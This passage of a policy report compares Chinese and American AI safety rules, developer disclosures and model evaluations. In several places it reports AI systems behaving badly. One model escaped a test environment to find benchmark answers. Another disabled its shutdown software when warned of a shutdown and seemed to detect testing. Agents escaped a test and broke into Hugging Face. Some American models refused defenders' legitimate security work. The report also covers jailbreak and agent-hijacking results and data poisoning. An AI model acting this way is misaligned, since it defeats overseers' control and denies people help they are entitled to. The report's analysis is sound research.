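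CAICT's emphasis has since changed. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In October Hu Naying, a safety official there, wrote in *AI越界警示* (2026) that CAICT had reproduced some of the recent incidents. Under certain test conditions, some leading models went beyond their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu warned against concluding that AI was generally out of control, and said that Chinese methods for testing dangerous autonomy still needed work. New evidence of the danger seems to have changed CAICT's view within a year, though Hu's article does not give a revised ranking.

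Counting entries in these official lists is a crude way to measure attention, but the pattern is clear.

| List | Effect on developers | Entries | Entries mainly about dangerous capabilities or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks for test questions (2024) | Companies need to cover them to get a model approved | 31 | None |
| TC260's priorities (2026) | Future standards, many of them advisory | 6 | One, on agents |
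| Wang Lihong's challenges (2026) | None directly | 5 | Two, on capability jumps and agents |
| Chen Yixin's risks (2026) | None directly | 6 | One, on cyberattacks |

Frontier risks get the most attention in the measures with the least legal force. Political content comes first in the tests a chatbot must pass, and child protection has its own binding rules. Nearly all the measures address privacy and data security. The ethics reviews could become an exception to the weak legal treatment of frontier risks, since they bind companies and can cover dangerous research.

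### Whom the rules protect

Critics object that this system protects the Communist Party more than the public. Puel argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. The order of the test questions and of Chen's list supports this view. So does the approval requirement, which applies to services based on their power to shape opinion, not on the model's other capabilities.

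The objection goes too far if it dismisses all the rules. The same regulator issued two that protect the public. One bans virtual partners for children, which benefits Chinese parents, and the other requires labels on fake videos, which could otherwise fool anyone.

Defenders of the system reply that the same review process could also test for safety. The CAC already requires companies to submit models before launch, its offices test them, and it can suspend a service. It could add questions about pathogens or malware to the test set without a new law. This is plausible because, as Sheehan points out, regulators keep reusing their tools. American officials would have to build much of this system from scratch.

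Adding questions would not be enough to turn tests of political content into good safety tests. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable when the failures are offensive answers, but not when one of them is a workable method for making a pathogen. Question-and-answer tests are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it works for hours with access to real systems. Hu recommends independently testing highly autonomous models before release, and testing them again after each major update or whenever they gain new tools or permissions. The present system also does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

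Some Chinese scholars want a law to fill that gap. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed that the State Council, China's cabinet, be able to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an extreme risk, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Concordia AI reports that his institute's latest proposals for a model law would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic loss of control. But two state media articles in April 2026 argued against a single AI law, one of them on the ground that conditions were not ripe. The government has not committed to a date for such a law.

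## What safety work do Chinese developers do, and how do their models test?

Few Chinese rules deal with dangerous capabilities, so developers that test for them mostly do so by choice. China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

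### Promises

In May 2024 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a dozen others. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 saying what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Zhipu missed the deadline, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

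More companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, when 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, made commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. Scott Singer took this pledge as a sign of agreement between leading developers in the two countries. The companies promised to red-team their models, set up internal safety teams and be open about what their models can do. The pledge did not include the Seoul signatories' promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous.

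The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. It is a network of existing bodies, such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, and it does more to represent China abroad than to test models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence pivotal but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference. The head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

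### Red lines and research

The most detailed Chinese answer to the question of when to stop comes from a research institute. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing, and Concordia AI published a framework covering seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that does AI research without control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
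- collusion between AI systems

Each danger has two thresholds. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the yellow and red lines, it should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, release or both. The framework follows what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would form a 45° line on a graph of the two.

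The laboratory tested recent frontier models, and none crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that models had crossed it for biology and chemistry. In a second round in 2026, they found that newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion, and that making 1% to 5% of a model's training data false was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. Hacking ability has grown so quickly since 2025 that the first round is a poor guide to today's models.

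These thresholds are voluntary, but they could gain force through TC260 because the laboratory's director chairs its working group on AI safety.

Chinese researchers outside the companies also do a good deal of safety work. The 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* surveyed frontier AI safety papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It found strong work on making models robust against attack, growing interest in testing for power-seeking and for chemical or biological misuse, and less work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Concordia AI's Brian Tse wrote in 2025 that the number of such papers had more than doubled in a year.

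Some of this research exposes faults in Chinese products. Peking University researchers found that a short question about paths in a tree diagram could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. But the growing number of papers is weak evidence about the companies' own practices, since a developer can ignore research it didn't commission.

### What the companies publish

The developers' promise of openness is the easiest one to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of them. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

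The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The count also gives a small model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, so it probably understates what companies disclose about their best models. Even so, a foreign official who looked for evidence of Chinese testing would usually have found none, and the self-fulfilling argument starts from that lack of evidence.

When a developer publishes no safety results, outsiders can't tell whether it ran any tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing beforehand, though it may have run tests and not disclosed them.

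Chinese developers' disclosure improved in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, lists several examples. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Hy4. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese company had published before. DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and then released the weights in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

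Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. The companies began disclosing more when the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones, which suggests that a close race does not always make companies less careful.

Some work labeled "safety" does not concern frontier risks. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new unit with the same rank as the company's main AI and video divisions. Its listed work is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data, and its head used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

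### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot went beyond disclosure and made a model worse at cyberattacks. Its Kimi K3 drew criticism in August 2026 for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. For the next version, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It kept the general coding material. The company said in October that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

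Moonshot measured the effect by training a similar version without the cuts and giving both the same in-house test, which asks a model to find and exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
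| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, partly because hacking draws on the coding skills that Moonshot kept. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

But the cuts did lower the model's rank, from above DeepSeek's rival open model to below it. They also seem to have done Moonshot little commercial harm, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

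Moonshot defined its aim by what other models can already do. If another company releases a better hacking model, Moonshot can publish one just as good without breaking its own rule. The other company's release would loosen Moonshot's standard even if that company had tested its model carefully, so this is an example of the position belief.

The Chinese government may also have influenced the decision. About a week before the launch, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to discover software flaws. Moonshot must have filtered its data before the proposal, because filtering comes before training, but it may have known the rules were coming.

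### What the American government found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has run the best-known tests of Chinese models. It has an obvious stake in the results. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

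| Published | Model | What the testers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, resistance to attack, censorship | Behind US models on nearly every benchmark and much easier to misuse |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship | Behind leading US models and heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields, cost | About eight months behind |
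| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with Britain's AI Security Institute) | Hacking | Far behind the best US models |

The 2025 DeepSeek test is the most relevant to carelessness because it measured how well the models' safeguards withstood attack. CAISI found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The American models complied with 8%. Agents that ran on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In the simulation, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

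That very large gap supports the American belief that Chinese developers had invested little in safeguards. But the result is more than a year old, and it doesn't explain why the safeguards were weak. DeepSeek may not have cared, or it may have lacked the people and computing power to do better. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) lists safety evaluation among the kinds of work hurt by China's shortage of advanced chips. If the chip shortage is the reason, export controls contribute to the weak safeguards that American officials complain about.

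The later tests mostly measured what the models can do. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro scored 32% on a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. These scores help show how close China is to the United States, but a low hacking score isn't evidence that a model's developer is careful.

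The Kimi K3 test did include a finding on safeguards: NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so this result doesn't show whose safeguards are better. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

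CAISI's interest in the outcome doesn't seem to have decided its findings. It chose its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. In 2025 it reported that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but it later found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. On censorship, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. One would expect this from a developer whose home regulator tests chatbots for political content.

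### What Chinese testers found

Chinese testers have published unflattering results too. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Concordia AI reports that when non-experts asked for code in plain language, they got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

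CAICT has a reason to be gentle, because its ministry wants the AI industry to grow and it works with the industry alliance to persuade companies to take part. This makes the poor scores more believable, and may also explain why CAICT anonymises most of its results. The anonymised results can show that Chinese models have a problem, but customers can't use them to choose a safer model, and companies with bad scores suffer little embarrassment. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register and said it would give certificates to those assessed and publish results.

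The scope of CAICT's tests has varied. The first version of its benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for a desire for power and hostility to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that the early 2025 update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. All 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10% of the time. CAICT did not return to deception and loss of control until February 2026.

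Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform lets readers compare Chinese and American models over time. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and gives each model a risk index that combines its dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that over one year the highest index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Those for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose early and then fell.

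In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that progress on preventing loss of control had stalled. It launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models with the same safeguards could produce such a rise, so it does not by itself mean that developers had become less careful.

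Concordia AI wants more safety work in China, which could lead it to stress the dangers. It also wants foreigners to recognise the work already done there, which could lead it to play the dangers down. Its finding that American model families had lower risk goes against this second aim, so the finding is probably sound.

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an unusually critical report on a single Chinese company's model. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the interface open to any customer, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that a shutdown was coming, it disabled the shutdown software in 39%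 of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, so users who forget that instruction take a much larger risk.

The model also often appeared to detect that Fangcun was testing it, so it may behave differently in normal use. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. Good scores are therefore less reassuring than they used to be, whichever country the model comes from.

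### Weights that no one can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to block users, watch for misuse or repair safeguards, as the British government's AISI points out. Users can also strip out the safeguards, as TC260 has warned. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation that found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind in safety. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) argues that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

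Open weights also have benefits. UK AISI notes that they give users a model that no provider can change or withdraw, and that some safety research needs them. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

Publishing weights also lets a rival check a model for itself. CAISI ran its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers, which no Chinese institute can do with the latest Claude or GPT model. American officials therefore have better access to Chinese models than Chinese officials have to American ones, even though American companies publish more about their testing.

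The reasons China experts give for publishing model weights don't include keeping pace with a careless rival, although companies could in principle publish for that reason. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* points to the influence China gains when people around the world build on its technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* adds that openness helps China cope with American limits on computing exports and strengthens its domestic chip industry. Chinese companies would have these reasons to publish even if they thought American laboratories were very careful.

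American critics object to more than missing safeguards. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent. It recommended building an American alternative, so its main complaint is about who supplies the models. It also found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Better test scores would do little to reassure someone who suspects this.

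Experts in both countries have looked for options between open and closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for deciding how widely to share a model according to its risks, and the Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may grade open models in a similar way. Concordia AI reads the draft export controls as stopping well short of ending open release. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest model closed show that companies can already make such distinctions without a rule. Limits on access work only if they are set before publication, because a later rule can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

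## Has China loosened its rules because of what it thinks of America?

China has clearly loosened its AI rules once, in 2023. American companies had just pulled ahead with ChatGPT, and the Chinese economy was in trouble. Neither fact concerns how carefully American laboratories test their models. Chinese officials, journalists and engineers have since said a lot about those laboratories, but they complain much more about American motives than about American testing.

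### Control when strong, growth when weak

Carnegie researchers Singer and Sheehan argued in July 2025 that China's leaders tighten control of technology when they feel strong and relax it when they feel vulnerable. They say this feeling depends on how Chinese technology compares with American technology and on how well China's economy is doing. They divided the years since 2017 into four periods.

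| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Very few |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | New rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and talk of a general AI law |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened rules on generative AI, and a delay to the general law |
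| From early 2025 | At the frontier after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | New labelling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek |

China's confidence in the second period rested on real successes. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many people in the Party thought the country had caught up in key areas of AI. Strict regulation therefore seemed unlikely to set the country back much. The authorities stopped the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The CAC, the internet regulator, wrote rules for recommendation algorithms because personalised feeds could displace the news that the Party wanted people to see.

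That confidence ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A month earlier, the United States had restricted exports of the chips used to train large models, and many in China feared this would cripple the country's AI industry. The damage was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the restrictions.

The CAC at first carried on as before. In April 2023 it published a draft that would have required developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars held meetings and published articles proposing softer wording. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final rules in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The National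 Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed them second, ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, so the commission's position suggested that growth now counted for more.

Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to pressure from American strength, the chip restrictions and the slump at home. They mention nobody who defended the softer rules on the grounds that American laboratories were careless. The law professor Zhang Linghan took the title of her analysis of the new rules from a phrase common in Party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", an official can present a looser rule as improving *anquan* whatever the Americans are doing.

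The 2023 change is also a weak example of cutting corners. The CAC dropped a standard that no model could have met and that covered what chatbots write rather than dangerous capabilities. Chinese interest in catastrophic risk grew while the content rules softened. Chinese representatives attended the first international AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, and senior academics close to the government began to warn about loss of control over AI. At a meeting in July 2024, the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety.

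The government delayed its general AI law in the same period, preferring small changes to existing rules. Technological confidence returned in 2025, but the government did not revive the law, and state media were still saying in 2026 that conditions were not ripe. This is consistent with Singer and Sheehan's account, since the economy was still weak. They also suggest that chatbots are treated more leniently partly because a chatbot's slip about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can spread across the country.

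### Did China follow American deregulation?

The best test of whether American carelessness loosens Chinese rules came in January 2025. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required companies to report safety tests. Anyone in Beijing who wanted weaker rules could have cited the revocation to justify them.

China has tightened its rules. Regulators adopted the labelling rules in March 2025, and the rules on AI companions and ethics committees followed in 2026. Singer and Sheehan also cite reports that provincial officials were screening DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff had surrendered their passports.

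This is good evidence that China does not generally copy American deregulation, but much weaker evidence about frontier risks, where China had few binding rules to remove. The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff protect secrets, but they do nothing for public safety.

The theory of cycles has its own difficulty, because China's technological confidence and its economy rose and fell together until 2025, so nobody can tell from those years which mattered more. Confidence also varied within the country. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned in January 2026 that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (Semafor, 2026). Yet *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June a manager at Alibaba's cloud business put China only "100 days behind" in the capability of frontier models.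 Regulators issued the final ethics rules three months after the executives' warning and made them stricter than the draft. Perhaps they didn't share the executives' view, or they discounted it because companies short of computing power have a reason to sound worried.

### What "fear-mongering" referred to

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for American companies to slow down AI development, but only as far as their lead over China allowed. He also asked Washington for measures against China that would protect that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

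Two days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which he said would hamper global governance of AI. He was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American national security, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), so the fear he objected to was at least partly fear of China. Many foreign reports took his remarks as a dismissal of the risks of AI. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 published its new framework, which includes warnings about loss of control.

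The timing of the official anger also suggests that the references to China provoked it. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese media gave these statements some coverage but the government did not respond. The September essay was more prominent, which may explain part of the difference, but it also described the Chinese Communist Party as the main authoritarian rival. Sheehan and Zhuang think the Party will always answer an attack on itself before answering a policy proposal.

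### The case that the slowdown is a trick

*Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, made the fullest case for distrusting American motives. Its reporters argued that a company that believed in slowing down would have behaved differently. They noted that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and that Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. Anthropic had also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years, and OpenAI, which endorsed the slowdown, had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

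Their sources offered two commercial explanations. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, said a slowdown would let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that tougher tests and outside audits would cost newcomers more than established companies. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had fought safety rules in Washington, made the same argument, and *Global Times* quoted him calling the proposal "a regulatory capture".

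The suspicion is reasonable, since established companies often benefit from costly rules, but a company can gain from a safety rule and still be right that it is needed. The claim that American companies were only asking others to slow down has also become harder to defend. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Qi in September that "no company will actually slow down". But on 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Altman said OpenAI had slowed internal work "at a real competitive cost", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

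Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, published a long essay about Anthropic at the end of August, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in part. The author says Anthropic suffers from an "American disease" and truly believes that its own safety standards are the world's. The author considers this lack of self-doubt the greatest danger of all. The essay asks for a scientific definition of a safety threat that both countries can accept, arguing that an American company that writes the definition will always find its competitors unsafe.

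That complaint resembles Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that the real threat is letting another nation set the standard. The dispute is about who decides, so an American laboratory could not settle it by testing its models more thoroughly.

The closest anyone came to accusing America of carelessness was Xin Qiang, a specialist in American studies at Fudan. He told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention, while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". His remark fits the first half of the self-fulfilling argument, in which the United States gives safety less priority, but he did not suggest that China should do the same in response. He worried that a winner-takes-all race would make common rules harder to write.

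### How Chinese commentators read the American incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some Chinese commentators used the incident to call American laboratories reckless. According to ChinaTalk, state-led accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". ChinaTalk adds that nationalist content attracts audiences and that Beijing may not have ordered the campaign.

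Much of the commentary, however, faulted American companies for having too many safeguards. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American models refused to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, said that strict American filters shut out the security teams that most need help (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*). State media have presented open models as the answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain", according to *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026).

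The story gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reviewed the technical reports on the break-in and found no evidence that open models had helped much with defence during the attack. But the Chinese version still matters because it makes weak model restrictions look like a safety advantage. Someone who accepts it could favour looser safeguards while believing that American ones are too tight, which is the opposite of the belief in the self-fulfilling argument.

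More technical commentators drew lessons for China from the American failure. *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, neutrally described how the agents had coordinated without instructions and asked how anyone could detect such behaviour in time. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou Hongyi, who co-founded the security company Qihoo 360, wanted hard limits on agents' running time, permissions and network access, and more rigorous disclosure of AI incidents. These commentators wanted stricter precautions at home, but they were advising companies and had no power to make rules.

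### An engineer joins the race

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post in mid-September whose reasoning comes close to that of an arms race. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make chips do a model's calculations quickly, and expects AI to match his work within a year. He carries on because, he argues, even if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would still develop and end his career, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

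Liu's reasoning would hold even if every other company tested its models perfectly. He assumes that his restraint would change nothing because the others would not stop, which is the reciprocity belief.

He also wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was being dramatic. In the race models, this is enmity near its maximum. He fears a society in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else makes do with feeble versions, and he trusts DeepSeek to share its models cheaply. Because his objection is to concentrated power, better evidence about Anthropic's safety tests would not change his mind.

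The post had more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). In a follow-up on 15 September, Liu said that the views were his own and that criticising Anthropic was not the point. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor made him remove it. Comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings about major risks as alarmism.

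Resentment of American labs among Chinese engineers predates the slowdown debate. After Amodei wrote about DeepSeek's early success, Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* relayed reactions from engineers and investors on WeChat. Many thought he was not entirely wrong but small-minded, and one listed the American executives calling for restrictions on China's AI industry. An essay in openDemocracy connects this mood to the memory of foreign domination, arguing that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" recalled the Opium Wars.

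Zhang thinks many Chinese observers misread American leaders by looking only at their interests. Political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls, and miss how sincerely some Americans believe what they say. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he thinks AI will make countries far more powerful. The attendee found this almost too simple to be true and asked if that was the only reason.

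### Scepticism outside the government

Sheehan and Zhuang looked beyond official statements and found "skepticism rather than rejection". Much of the coverage in technology and business media reported what each American executive had said about pacing. Some sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. People who thought American companies merely careless would have little reason to consider slowing down with them.

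Private interest of this kind is hard to measure, and Sheehan and Zhuang say that the Chinese technical and policy community is not embracing pacing. Senior figures have continued to oppose it in public. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". This was two days after the American companies disclosed their delays. Faisal gives more of the discussion, relaying a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

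Gao wanted to restrict only systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few chief executives set the pace. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, where strict safety requirements coexist with innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

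Gao's argument resembles the one that softened the rules in 2023. But he would restrict the systems that worry researchers who study loss of control, and Gong's aviation model would be stricter than anything either country now requires. Both could reject an American slowdown and still support strict safety rules.

### Can suspicion lower standards by another route?

Distrust of American motives could still make China less careful, because someone who thinks a warning is a trick may conclude that the danger is invented. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that talk of runaway AI was a "packaged narrative" protecting the interests of capital. Liu Dian goes further and treats audits, a safety measure, as a barrier to competition. A regulator who agreed with him might refuse to require them in China. Transformer concludes that the story of an AI race is distorting debates about AI rules in both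 countries and crowding out meaningful policy.

So far Chinese technical bodies have judged the warning separately from the people giving it, since both TC260 and CAICT took the American incidents seriously. Chinese companies may even trust American laboratories too much, if Chorzempa is right that they expect to borrow American solutions to alignment.

Leaders could be saying something different in private. State newspapers publish partly for foreign readers, and a government that wants to look responsible would not announce that it was copying American carelessness. The Soviet officials who expanded their biological weapons programme did not announce their reasons either. However, an official who wanted to use American behaviour as an excuse would need to persuade colleagues, and that argument would probably leak into the Chinese-language debate. The arguments from engineers and analysts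 that have become public are mostly about power and profit.

Domestic events seem to explain Beijing's actions better than its view of America does. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compares AI safety with climate policy a decade ago and argues that China will act seriously only when it sees the problem as its own, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese agencies issued warnings about OpenClaw within weeks of its spread among Chinese users. But after the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, the science ministry's newspaper reported the facts without proposing any new policy.

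## How careful are American labs, and do their rules bend to rivals?

American AI companies publish far more than their Chinese competitors about how they test models and what they do with the results. Several have also written clauses about what they might do if another developer took fewer precautions. These clauses match the self-fulfilling argument more closely than anything American politicians have said about China, because a rival's carelessness triggers them.

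### What the companies promise

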